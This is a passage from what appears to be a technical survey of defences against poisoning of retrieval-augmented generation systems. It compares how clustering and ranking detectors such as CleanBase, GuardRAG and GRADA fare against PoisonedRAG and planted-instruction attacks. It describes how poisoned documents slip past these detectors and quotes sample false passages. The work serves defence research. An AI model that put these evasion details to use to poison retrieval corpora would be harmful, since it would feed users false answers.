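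The evidence that poisoned documents have low similarity to benign ones is mixed. In Jiao and colleagues' measurements on Natural Questions, the distance between poisoned and benign documents was only slightly larger than the distance between benign documents. On MS-MARCO it was smaller for both versions of PoisonedRAG, so the typical poisoned document resembled the benign documents more than they resembled one another. This is the opposite of what GRADA requires, at least with GuardRAG's embedding model. In the same tests, the poisoned documents were unusually similar to one another.

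It may be possible to widen the cross-class gap by removing what all the documents share. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate language model to read the question alone and then the question with each document. They record the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the text, and measure how far each document shifts it. After discarding the dimensions that barely respond and limiting unusually large shifts, they subtract the average:

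$$z_i=\delta_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the shift that document *i* causes and *k* is the number of documents. The average shift mostly reflects the common topic, so the remainder $z_i$ should better reflect the document's particular claim. The detector compares these remainders by cosine similarity.

Applying the same subtraction to the embeddings in the eight-document example lowers the similarity between benign documents from 0.60 to 0.08 and cross-class similarity from 0.40 to −0.48, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.56. The poisoned documents are still the most similar to one another, at 0.79. Subtracting the topic makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show which group is benign.

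Quan and colleagues settle that question by assuming that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. Their proof also requires the benign remainders to be close together and every poisoned remainder to be at least a minimum distance from every benign one. It doesn't depend on how similar the poisoned documents are to one another, so it also covers a single poisoned document. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not meet the assumed minimum distance.

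### How much the measure matters

Zheng and colleagues ran the same ranking method with three kinds of edge. They planted one black-box PoisonedRAG document per question and counted how often it was still among the five documents passed to the model:

| Edge measure | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 55% | 69% | 84% |
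| BM25 | 25% | 34% | 64% |
| BM25 with the question penalty | 13% | 19% | 19% |

Word overlap isolated the poisoned document much better than embeddings did, possibly because a fluent false passage matches the topic of the benign documents without sharing many of their rarer words. The poor results on HotpotQA are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is its multi-step questions, which need evidence about several subjects, but in Jiao and colleagues' tests the benign HotpotQA documents were slightly closer together than those from the other collections.

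Jin and colleagues changed the embedding model and the similarity function in CleanBase while leaving everything else alone. Besides Contriever, they tried two other common retrieval models, ANCE and Contriever-msmarco, which is CleanBase's default. The attack was again black-box PoisonedRAG:

| Embedding model and function | Poisoned documents missed, Natural Questions | Benign documents flagged, Natural Questions | Poisoned documents missed, FiQA | Benign documents flagged, FiQA |
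|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco, cosine | 9.6% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Contriever, cosine | 41.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| ANCE, cosine | 92.6% | 0.6% | 25.8% | 0.3% |
| Contriever-msmarco, Euclidean distance | 31.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Contriever-msmarco, dot product | 91.4% | 3.3% | 86.2% | 1.8% |

The dot product does badly because long embeddings inflate it. Suppose two poisoned documents have embeddings of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.92, so their dot product is also 0.92. A benign document with an embedding of length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.50 to one of them has a dot product of 1.0 with it, so it counts as the nearer neighbour. A few documents with long embeddings can fill the neighbour lists of many others and push out the poisoned ones. If CleanBase scaled all embeddings to length 1 first, all three functions would pick the same neighbours.

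The choice of embedding model is harder to get right in advance. Plain Contriever missed 41.6% of the poisoned documents on Natural Questions and none on FiQA, so a good result on one collection doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A defender who has only clean documents can measure false alarms but not misses. Judged by false alarms alone, ANCE looks like the best of the three models, but it missed more than 90% of the poisoned documents on Natural Questions.

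## Flagging groups of documents that are too similar

The most direct relational detectors find groups of very similar documents and remove them. They rely on the assumption that legitimate documents are seldom as similar to one another as an attacker's. Fraud researchers made a similar assumption before RAG existed. FRAUDAR, a 2016 method, finds fake reviewers and followers by searching for unusually dense groups of links between accounts and the things they review or follow.

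Every such detector needs a rule for deciding when documents are too similar. CleanBase derives its rule from the whole collection. TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG filter the candidate set, so they can use only the few documents retrieved for one question.

### Cliques in a whole collection

CleanBase has three steps. It first builds the nearest-neighbour graph described in the previous section. It then draws a random half of the edges, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their weights, and deletes every edge in the graph whose weight is not above

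$$\tau=\mu+z\sigma$$

where *z* is 2.5 by default. Finally, it searches the remaining graph for cliques of three or more documents and removes all their members from the collection. A document is lost if it has two close companions that are also close to each other.

The mean μ describes nearest neighbours, which are already fairly similar, so an edge has to be strong even compared with other edges between near neighbours. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of the edges would pass. If edges also passed independently, the chance of all three sides of a given triangle passing would be about one in four million. CleanBase flags far more benign documents than these assumptions predict, presumably because close benign documents also come in groups.

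Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections, planting five documents for each target question in the PoisonedRAG attacks:

| Collection | Benign documents flagged | Black-box PoisonedRAG documents missed | White-box PoisonedRAG documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
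| ArguAna | 1.0–1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact | 0.1–0.3% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Average | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

CleanBase's false positive rate averages under 2%, far below PromptGuard's 27.9%. On Natural Questions, however, it removed about 450 of the 500 black-box poisoned documents and about 48,000 benign ones, so roughly 99% of the documents it removed were benign.

CleanBase missed more of the planted documents when they shared less text. It missed at most 2.0% of the documents in the five attacks that plant explicit instructions, most of which use a small set of templates. It caught every document from GASLITEing, which starts each passage with the same fixed text. Black-box PoisonedRAG documents share an opening question, but a language model wrote the rest of each one separately. Phantom, an attack that activates when a trigger word appears in the user's question, uses more varied passages,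 and CleanBase missed 16.5% of them.

White-box PoisonedRAG was the hardest to detect, because its documents can all be near the question and still be some distance from each other. This doesn't explain why CleanBase missed 72.6% of them on Natural Questions but only 0.2% on ArguAna. One possible factor is that τ is recalculated for each collection and will be higher where benign neighbours are closer together or more unevenly spaced.

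### The effect on answers

On HotpotQA, CleanBase reduced the success rate of the black-box attack from 97% to 6%. The share of retrieved documents that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 1.0%. Some of the remaining 6% is probably unrelated to poisoning, because in three other HotpotQA tests the model gave the attacker's answer to 3% or 4% of questions even though CleanBase had left no poisoned documents in the results.

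Against the white-box attack on Natural Questions, CleanBase found only about a quarter of the planted documents, and the attack's success rate fell from 91% to 73%. For most target questions, the system evidently still retrieved enough of the attacker's documents to change the answer. Across the six collections, CleanBase cut the average success rate from 52.7% to 8.3% for the black-box attack and from 58.3% to 29.5% for the white-box attack.

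### What each step contributes

Jin and colleagues also removed or replaced the steps one at a time. These are the results for black-box PoisonedRAG:

| Version of CleanBase | Benign flagged, Natural Questions | Poisoned missed, Natural Questions | Benign flagged, FiQA | Poisoned missed, FiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| No threshold | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
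| No nearest-neighbour step | Too many edges to search | Too many edges to search | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| Neighbours must choose each other | 1.5% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Dense subgraph instead of cliques | 1.8% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Two neighbours of the same document are often neighbours of each other, so without the threshold almost every document belongs to a triangle. The nearest-neighbour step affects accuracy less than the threshold does, but without it CleanBase flagged a quarter of FiQA's benign documents, even with *z* raised to 6.

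Over all nine attacks, the stricter neighbour rule lowered the average false positive rate only from 1.9% to 1.5%, but raised the average share of poisoned documents missed from 6.6% to 13.4%. This drawback is not apparent in the table.

The last row replaces cliques with a standard algorithm for finding the densest part of a graph, which is closer to how FRAUDAR works. This algorithm maximises the average number of edges per document, so it can miss a small group if a larger one scores higher. The clique method counts even a clique of three, which makes it better suited to detecting attacks that plant only five documents per question.

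*SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a simpler way to clean a collection. It divides the documents into clusters and drops any document whose similarity to its cluster's centre is above a threshold. The result depends heavily on where the cluster boundaries fall. In the eight-document example from the previous section, if the benign and poisoned documents form separate clusters, each poisoned document has a similarity of 0.97 to its cluster's centre and each benign document has 0.82. If all eight share one cluster, the values are 0.79 and 0.75, which leaves hardly any room for a threshold between them. In a collection of millions, a cluster would usually contain far more benign documents than poisoned ones.

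### Why the same threshold can fail in a small set

In a large collection, the threshold τ works because the poisoned documents barely affect it. Planting five documents for each of 100 questions creates 1,000 pairs of poisoned documents that target the same question. The nearest-neighbour graph of Natural Questions has at least 13 million edges, so these pairs make up less than 0.01% of the edges.

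A candidate set is different. The eight documents in the example have only seven possible neighbours each, so linking every document to its ten nearest neighbours keeps all 28 edges. Ten edges join benign documents at 0.60, three join poisoned documents at 0.92 and 15 are cross-class edges at 0.40. Their mean is 0.527 and their standard deviation is 0.165. With *z* = 2.5, the threshold is

$$\tau=0.527+2.5\times0.165\approx0.94$$

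which is higher than the similarity between the poisoned documents. CleanBase would delete every edge and miss the poisoned trio. With *z* = 2, the threshold is 0.86 and CleanBase would catch all three.

The poisoned edges go undetected because they raise the threshold. Only three edges are poisoned, but they account for 61% of the variance. If the threshold at *z* = 2.5 were calculated from the other 25 edges alone, it would be about 0.72, and the poisoned documents would stand out clearly.

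Lowering *z* does not solve the problem in general. If a fraction *p* of the edges are poisoned, then the average poisoned edge can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the overall mean, however similar the poisoned documents are. When three of ten documents are poisoned, *p* is 3/45 and the limit is 3.7. When five of ten are poisoned, *p* is 10/45 and the limit falls to 1.9, so even *z* = 2 is too high for the average poisoned edge. An attacker who plants more documents would be harder to detect with this rule, the reverse of what a relational detector should achieve. Filters for candidate sets therefore need another way to separate the groups.

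### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses K-means clustering to split the retrieved documents into two clusters. K-means starts with two provisional centres and assigns each document to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned documents and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means always returns two clusters, even when there has been no attack, so TrustRAG also has to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. It uses thresholds of 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording by the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Documents that share a topic but little wording should pass the ROUGE-L check.

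In the eight-document example, the best split puts the five benign documents in one cluster and the three poisoned ones in the other. The average similarity is 0.60 in the benign cluster and 0.92 in the poisoned one, so only the poisoned cluster exceeds 0.85. TrustRAG would remove that cluster if its three documents also share enough wording.

The remaining documents go to a second stage, in which the language model writes a short passage answering the question from its own knowledge. It compares this passage with the documents and discards those that seem irrelevant, manipulative or inconsistent with the rest. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

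Zhou and colleagues varied the number of planted documents while retrieving five passages per question. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Planted documents | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

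Clustering is very effective against two or more planted documents but weak against one, which has no other planted document to cluster with. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ROUGE-L check in the single-document test, TrustRAG found more of the poisoned documents but kept only 55% of the benign ones, compared with 86% with the check. They chose to keep more benign documents and leave a lone poisoned document to the second stage.

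The higher success rate with four planted documents also appears on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. K-means may sometimes put one of the four in a cluster with the only benign document, and the ROUGE-L check would then keep both.

When all five retrieved documents are poisoned, TrustRAG removes nearly everything. The system still answered 83% of the Natural Questions set correctly, so most of the answers must have come from the model's memory. That fallback can work for well-known facts, but people often add retrieval because the model doesn't know the answer.

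Jin and colleagues independently tested TrustRAG against the white-box attack on Natural Questions. It reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 1%, while CleanBase reduced it to 73%. However, TrustRAG also discarded many more useful documents than CleanBase.

Their results also show that TrustRAG's filtering did poorly against the plainest planted instructions, where an average of 79% of the remaining documents were still poisoned. This attack fills in a single template, so all the documents planted for a question should be identical, and K-means cannot meaningfully divide five identical points into two clusters. The results on ArguAna fit this explanation, since only four of the five retrieved documents there were poisoned and TrustRAG removed them all. TrustRAG's second stage limited the damage on the other datasets, and the attack succeeded only 9% of the time on average.

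### RAGDefender

RAGDefender estimates how many retrieved documents are poisoned, then identifies which ones. Kim, Lee and Koo estimate the number one way for questions that a single passage can answer and another way for questions that need several passages.

For single-passage questions, RAGDefender uses agglomerative clustering. This method starts with each document as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, here until two remain. RAGDefender must then guess which of them is the attacker's. It finds the five most important terms in the retrieved documents using TF-IDF, a score that favours words that are frequent in a text but uncommon across the set. It counts the documents that contain more than half of these terms and calls the count $N_{\text{terms}}$. The estimated number of poisoned documents is

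$$N_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}n_{\min} & \text{if } N_{\text{terms}}\le |R|/2\\ |R|-n_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where |*R*| is the number of retrieved documents and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller cluster. If the key terms are widespread, RAGDefender assumes that the attacker has the larger cluster.

For questions that need several passages, benign documents may cover different subjects and not form a cluster, so RAGDefender instead calculates each document's mean and median similarity to the others. It estimates $N_{\text{adv}}$ as the number of documents whose mean is above the average of all the means and whose median is above the median of all the medians.

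Both methods lead to the same final step. RAGDefender keeps the most similar pairs, as many as $N_{\text{adv}}$ documents could form (and at least one), and gives each document the score

$$f_i=\sum_{j:\,(i,j)\in P}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)^2$$

where *P* is the set of selected pairs and all the similarities are positive. It then removes the $N_{\text{adv}}$ documents with the highest scores.

Kim, Lee and Koo illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. Four poisoned passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice as the capital, while the benign passage calls Paris the "heart of France". Clustering separates the four poisoned passages from the benign one. The top three terms are "capital", "France" and "city", and four passages contain at least two of them, so RAGDefender estimates that four are poisoned. The six most similar pairs all come from the four poisoned passages,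 and RAGDefender removes those passages. Their similar wording and subject expose them even though their answers contradict one another.

The key-term rule is risky because benign documents use the question's words too. Suppose the system retrieves four similar benign documents and one poisoned document that is less similar to them, and all five contain the key terms. RAGDefender would estimate that four documents are poisoned, find that the benign documents form the six most similar pairs, and remove all four, leaving the model with only the poisoned document. The estimate is also never zero, since neither cluster can be empty, so RAGDefender removes at least one document even when there is no attack.

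In the eight-document example, if the key terms appear in no more than half of the documents, the single-passage method correctly estimates that three documents are poisoned and removes those three. If the terms appear in more than half, it estimates five and removes two benign documents along with the three poisoned ones.

The multi-passage method misses the attack, estimating that there are zero poisoned documents. Each poisoned document has a mean similarity of 0.549 to the others, which is above the overall average of 0.527, but its median is only 0.40 because most of the other documents are benign. The benign documents have higher medians but below-average means, so no document passes both the mean and the median test. A poisoned document's median is high only when around half or more of the other documents are also poisoned, so the method suits attacks in which poisoned documents make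 up much of the candidate set.

Most of the published tests are of that kind. Kim, Lee and Koo planted between one and six times as many poisoned documents as benign ones. On HotpotQA, where RAGDefender uses the multi-passage method, the attack success rate averaged 15% across six language models when the numbers were equal, and 9% when there were twice as many poisoned documents as benign ones.

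On Natural Questions with four poisoned documents for every benign one, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89% to 2%. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers, reduced it only to 69%. Combining answers is bound to work poorly when most of the documents support the attacker's answer.

Both parts of RAGDefender are necessary. With six poisoned documents per benign one, the average attack success rate was 34% when RAGDefender only grouped the documents, and 52% when it assumed that half the documents were poisoned instead of estimating the number. With both parts, the rate was 5%. The clustering method also mattered. In a similar test, 6% of attacks succeeded with agglomerative clustering, compared with 16% with K-means.

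It is less clear how many benign documents RAGDefender removes. With 20 poisoned and five benign documents per question on Natural Questions, it caught 94% of the poisoned documents, or about 18.8 per question. On average, it estimated that 21.4 documents were poisoned. Since it removes as many documents as it estimates are poisoned, it must also have removed about 2.6 of the five benign ones. Elsewhere, Kim, Lee and Koo report that RAGDefender missed 3% of poisoned documents and removed no benign ones. That may describe a different test, but it is hard to reconcile with an estimate that is too high on average.

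One missed document answered a question about which county Berne, New York, is in. The correct passage, from a property website, places the town in Albany County. The poisoned one calls Albany County a common misconception and says the town is in Saratoga County. Kim, Lee and Koo attribute such misses to poisoned passages that closely resemble genuine ones.

### GuardRAG

GuardRAG doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance, so it can find that no group is suspicious. After retrieving ten documents and dropping near-duplicates, it sets a distance threshold for the question, clusters the documents and removes at most one cluster.

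To set the threshold, GuardRAG finds the distance from each document *j* to its nearest neighbour:

$$\delta_j=\min_{t\ne j}\|h_j-h_t\|$$

Here $h_j$ is the document's embedding, scaled to length 1. GuardRAG sorts these distances from smallest to largest, looks for the biggest jump between consecutive values, and puts the threshold in the middle of it:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{\delta_{(m)}+\delta_{(m+1)}}{2}$$

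where the biggest jump is between the *m*th and the next distance. If there is a tight group, its members should have short distances and the other documents longer ones, with a jump between them.

Even a clean candidate set has a biggest jump, so Jiao and colleagues added a cap of about 0.702, which is 0.8 times the average distance they had measured between benign documents (0.877). If $\hat\tau$ is above the cap, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero, so no clusters form.

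It then runs agglomerative clustering, merging clusters as long as the average distance between their members is within the threshold. Each resulting cluster $C_i$ with at least three documents gets a suspicion score:

$$S_i=\cos(q,c_i)\cdot\log(|C_i|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{r_i+\varepsilon}$$

Here *q* is the question's embedding, $c_i$ is the centre of cluster *i* and $r_i$ is the average distance of its documents from that centre. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A cluster scores highly if it is large, compact and close to the question. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score.

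In the eight-document example, each poisoned document is 0.40 from its nearest neighbour and each benign document is 0.894 from its own. The only jump is between these values, so the threshold is about 0.65, which is below the cap. Only the poisoned documents merge, and GuardRAG removes those three. The three edges between poisoned documents, which inflated CleanBase's threshold, help GuardRAG because they create the jump.

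The score would still correctly identify the poisoned cluster for removal if the benign documents had formed a cluster too. With natural logarithms, the three poisoned documents score 5.2 and the five benign documents score 2.7. The benign cluster's larger size raises its score, but the poisoned cluster is about two and a half times as compact.

However, GuardRAG uses the score only to rank clusters and sets no minimum score for removal, so if the only cluster of three or more documents is benign, GuardRAG removes it.

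### How well GuardRAG works

Jiao and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three collections, with five planted documents per question. The attack success rates are averages over six language models:

| Attack and collection | Poisoned documents missed | Benign documents removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, Natural Questions | 0% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Black-box, HotpotQA | 0% | 3% | 4.0% |
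| Black-box, MS-MARCO | 5% | 10% | 8.0% |
| White-box, Natural Questions | 2% | 2% | 5.7% |
| White-box, HotpotQA | 1% | 1% | 6.0% |
| White-box, MS-MARCO | 13% | 8% | 16.2% |

GuardRAG also missed at most 2% of the template-based PoisonCraft documents on every collection. Both versions of PoisonedRAG were hardest to detect on MS-MARCO, as expected from the previous section, where its poisoned documents were unusually close to the benign ones.

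GuardRAG's white-box result on Natural Questions contrasts sharply with that of CleanBase, which missed 72.6% of the poisoned documents there. GuardRAG needs the planted documents to be closer together than the other documents retrieved for the same question, whereas CleanBase needs them to stand out among millions of nearest neighbours. GuardRAG also accepts a cluster if its documents are close enough on average, while CleanBase requires three strong edges. The two tests used different embedding models, though, so the thresholds may not explain the whole difference.

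A separate test on HotpotQA compared retrieving five documents with retrieving ten, using Llama-2-13B and three planted documents. Without filtering, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with five documents and 74% with ten, so retrieving more barely helped by itself. Clustering and removal reduced the success rate to 8% with five documents and 3% with ten. The larger set had a much bigger effect on the share of correct answers, which rose from 60% to 86% because more benign documents remained after filtering.

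Jiao and colleagues also compared GuardRAG with ReliabilityRAG, which looks for a large set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. Both methods received the same ten black-box candidates per question. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model and collection | Planted documents | No defence | ReliabilityRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 3 | 32% | 16% | 6% |
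| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 5 | 30% | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 3 | 22% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 5 | 40% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 3 | 22% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, MS-MARCO | 5 | 23% | 40% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 3 | 74% | 18% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 5 | 77% | 48% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 3 | 68% | 14% | 4% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 5 | 80% | 30% | 2% |
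| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 3 | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS-MARCO | 5 | 87% | 42% | 8% |

Attacks succeeded less often against GuardRAG than against ReliabilityRAG in every case except MS-MARCO with three planted documents, where the two tied. Each test had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but most of these are large. The gap was widest with five planted documents. Five of the ten candidates then supported the same false answer, and some of the others were probably irrelevant, so the largest consistent set was often the attacker's. With GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG was worse than no defence on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

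On MS-MARCO, GuardRAG did better against five planted documents than against three. It can only remove clusters of at least three documents, so if the retriever misses one of three planted documents, or clustering separates it from the others, GuardRAG cannot remove the remaining two.

Two questions show how the jump rule succeeds and fails. The first asks what a football statistics federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five poisoned passages give the answer as the world's best defender instead of the world's best goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances range from 0.319 to 0.362, while the shortest among the other five passages is 0.611. The threshold is 0.486, so GuardRAG removes exactly the five poisoned passages, and the model answers correctly.

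The other question asks which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five poisoned passages say Montgomery County, four benign ones say or imply Lehigh County, and the tenth document is a page of apartment listings. Two of the benign passages are only 0.311 apart, closer than any poisoned passage is to its nearest neighbour. The biggest jump in distance is from 0.572, for the last of these nine passages, to 0.822, for the apartment listings. This gives a threshold of 0.697, just under the cap, so the nine passages form one cluster and GuardRAG removes them all. The model still answered "Lehigh County", but it had only the apartment listings left.

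In this case an irrelevant document determined the threshold. If the listings had been about 0.01 farther from their nearest neighbour, the threshold would have exceeded the cap, and GuardRAG would have passed all ten documents to the model, including the five poisoned ones.

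## Ranking documents by the support of the others

CleanBase, GuardRAG and similar detectors remove documents that are unusually close to one another. GRADA instead treats a document's similarity to the other retrieved documents as support, and drops the documents with the least support. This works against a lone poisoned document, which cluster removal can't catch, but it also lets several poisoned documents support each other.

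### How GRADA ranks documents

GRADA retrieves at least twice as many documents as the model will read, usually ten for a final five. It joins each pair, *i* and *j*, with an edge whose weight $w_{ij}$ is based on their similarity. In the version that worked best, $w_{ij}$ is their similarity in shared words (BM25) minus the question penalty described earlier, which is 0.4 times the two documents' combined similarity to the question.

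The scoring comes from PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders designed for web search. Under PageRank, a page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it. GRADA uses similarity edges in place of links. Each of the *n* retrieved documents starts with a score of 1/*n*, and GRADA then updates all the scores repeatedly:

$$s_i^{(t)}=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq j}w_{jk}}\,s_j^{(t-1)}$$

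The damping factor *d* is 0.85. At each step, a document passes 85% of its score to the others in proportion to the edge weights, and every document receives an equal share of the remaining 15%. Once the scores settle, GRADA keeps the highest-scoring half of the documents.

Take the cosine similarities from the earlier eight-document example, but with only one poisoned document among the five benign ones, and leave out the penalty. Each benign document has edges worth 4 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 2.80, so 0.40/2.80 of what it passes on goes to the poisoned document. If *p* and *b* are the final scores of a poisoned and a benign document, then

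$$p=\frac{0.15}{6}+0.85\times5\times\frac{0.40}{2.80}\,b,\qquad p+5b=1$$

This gives *p* = 0.131 and *b* = 0.174, so the poisoned document ranks last.

The penalty makes the gap much wider. The poisoned document's similarity to the question is 0.85 and a benign document's is 0.70. The edge between them becomes 0.40 − 0.4 × 1.55, which is negative and counts as zero. Edges between benign documents shrink to 0.04 but stay positive. With no edges left, the poisoned document keeps only its equal share of 0.025, while each benign document scores 0.167.

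### Results against one poisoned document

Zheng and colleagues tested GRADA on three collections with five language models (the conference version lists a sixth). They used 100 questions per collection, repeated each run three times, and planted one poisoned document per question. Their four attacks were both versions of PoisonedRAG, planted instructions, and Phantom. These are the success rates of the two black-box attacks with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

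| Edge measure | False claims, HotpotQA | False claims, Natural Questions | False claims, MS-MARCO | Instructions, HotpotQA | Instructions, Natural Questions | Instructions, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.0% | 55.7% | 46.5% | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Embedding similarity | 48.6% | 26.1% | 29.0% | 33% | 2% | 3% |
| BM25 | 45.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 42% | 12% | 2% |
| BM25 with the question penalty | 10.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 27% | 2% | 1% |

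On Natural Questions, the full method cut the success rate of false claims from 55.7% to 3%. Without the penalty, GRADA did much worse on HotpotQA's multi-step questions. Even with the penalty, more than a quarter of the planted instructions still worked on HotpotQA. The white-box results were similar. The full method held PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 4% and 7% on the three collections. It held Phantom's to zero on two of them, but to only 23% on HotpotQA.

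Part of GRADA's benefit comes from reordering documents rather than removing them. When Zheng and colleagues retrieved only five documents from MS-MARCO, so that GRADA could reorder them but not drop any, the attack's success rate still fell to 21%. Retrieving ten and dropping five lowered it to 10%. A poisoned document's position matters because language models often give less weight to text in the middle of a long prompt.

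Ordinary rerankers, which sort documents by how well they match the question, barely helped. With the better of the two that Zheng and colleagues tried, false claims still succeeded 46.5% of the time on Natural Questions, as one might expect when the attacker has copied the question into the document.

The penalty reduced accuracy on HotpotQA questions with no attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of exactly correct answers fell from 64.3% to 50.0%. The share for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 60.0% to 32.0%, not far above the 26.0% it scored with no documents at all. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better with the filter than without it.

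The likely reason is that a question about two subjects needs a passage on each. If most of the retrieved passages concern one of them, the passage on the other has little support, so GRADA can't distinguish it from a lone poisoned document.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tested GRADA independently and found the same weakness. On clean HotpotQA questions, GRADA lowered a measure of word overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.25. It was the fastest of the four defences timed, at 0.9 seconds per question for the whole system.

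### When poisoned documents support one another

The next case puts all three poisoned documents back into the example, still without the penalty. Their similarity to one another is 0.92, so each one's edges add up to 2 × 0.92 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.84. A benign document's edges add up to 4 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.40 = 3.60. The poisoned documents score 0.129 each and the benign ones 0.122, so the poisoned documents take the first three places. Keeping the top half would give the model three poisoned documents and one benign one.

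With two poisoned documents, the benign ones still score higher, at 0.146 to 0.135. With three poisoned documents out of eight, the poisoned ones score higher. Zheng and colleagues retrieve extra documents to keep the attacker from holding a majority, but in this example a minority is enough, because the attacker's documents are much closer to one another than the benign ones are.

The penalty doesn't rescue the example either. It removes all the edges between poisoned and benign documents, which leaves two separate groups. PageRank divides each document's score by its total edge weight, so it makes no difference how strong the edges inside a separate group are, and all eight documents end up tied at 0.125. If the program breaks ties by the retriever's order, the poisoned documents come first. (BM25 scores are on a different scale, so the penalty could behave differently there.)

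Web search had this problem long ago, when spammers built link farms, sets of pages that link to one another to raise their PageRank. Zheng and colleagues mention link farms in their review of earlier work, and they propose merging an attacker's near-copies before ranking. In the example, merging the three poisoned documents would leave only one, and GRADA works in that case. But Zheng and colleagues didn't test this step, so their main results depend on first solving the clustering problem from the previous section.

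In one test with more poisoned documents, half of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned. The full method removed 38% of the poisoned documents, and the attack's success rate fell by 27%. The version based on embeddings was hardly better than no defence. Keeping five of the ten documents at random would have removed half of the poisoned ones on average, so the ranking kept more of them than random selection would have.

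The number of benign documents matters as much as the number of poisoned ones. Yin and colleagues planted five documents per question, made with the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, in a pool of 50 clean passages. GRADA reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 61% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on MS-MARCO. If GRADA ranked the whole pool, these results fit the arithmetic above, since at the similarities in the example an attacker would need 20 poisoned documents to outrank 50 benign ones. White-box documents also tend to be less alike, so they support one another less.

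*DiscourseFlip* (2026) tested GRADA against attacks that try to shift opinions, and reports that it worked well on isolated planted instructions but much less well on naturally written passages.

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It uses each retrieved document as a query, compares the resulting ranking with the ranking for the user's question, and counts close agreement between the two as a sign of poisoning. In the eight-document example, the three poisoned documents rank above the five benign ones when the query is the user's question or any of the poisoned documents. When the query is a benign document, the other benign ones rank first. BiRD lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG by up to 54%. If a document is very similar to others near the question, GRADA favours it and BiRD penalizes it. Which treatment is right depends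 on whether the attacker planted those other documents.

### Measuring distance from a consensus

RAGSentinel also favours documents that agree with the others, but limits how much the documents in a small group can support one another. It starts from the remainders $z_i$ described earlier, which represent the shift each document causes in the hidden state of a separate language model, minus the average shift. It then searches for the centre of the majority of these remainders.

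The ordinary average is no use as a centre, since subtracting it has already made the average of the remainders zero. Quan and colleagues use the geometric median instead, the point with the smallest total distance to all the remainders:

$$c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|x-z_i\|$$

A few distant points can shift an average by any amount, but their effect on the geometric median is limited as long as they are a minority.

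RAGSentinel gives each document two distances. The anchor distance is $1-\cos(z_i,c)$, and the local distance is the average of $1-\cos(z_i,z_j)$ over the document's nearest neighbours. With ten documents it uses four neighbours, so if four documents are poisoned, each poisoned document has only three others like it and at least one of its neighbours is benign. The final score is a weighted average of the two distances, with more weight on whichever varies more within the candidate set.

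The cutoff depends on *R*, the smallest radius that covers half of the documents. RAGSentinel widens it to

$$R_{\text{adp}}=\left(1+\frac{1}{1+\sigma_d}\right)R$$

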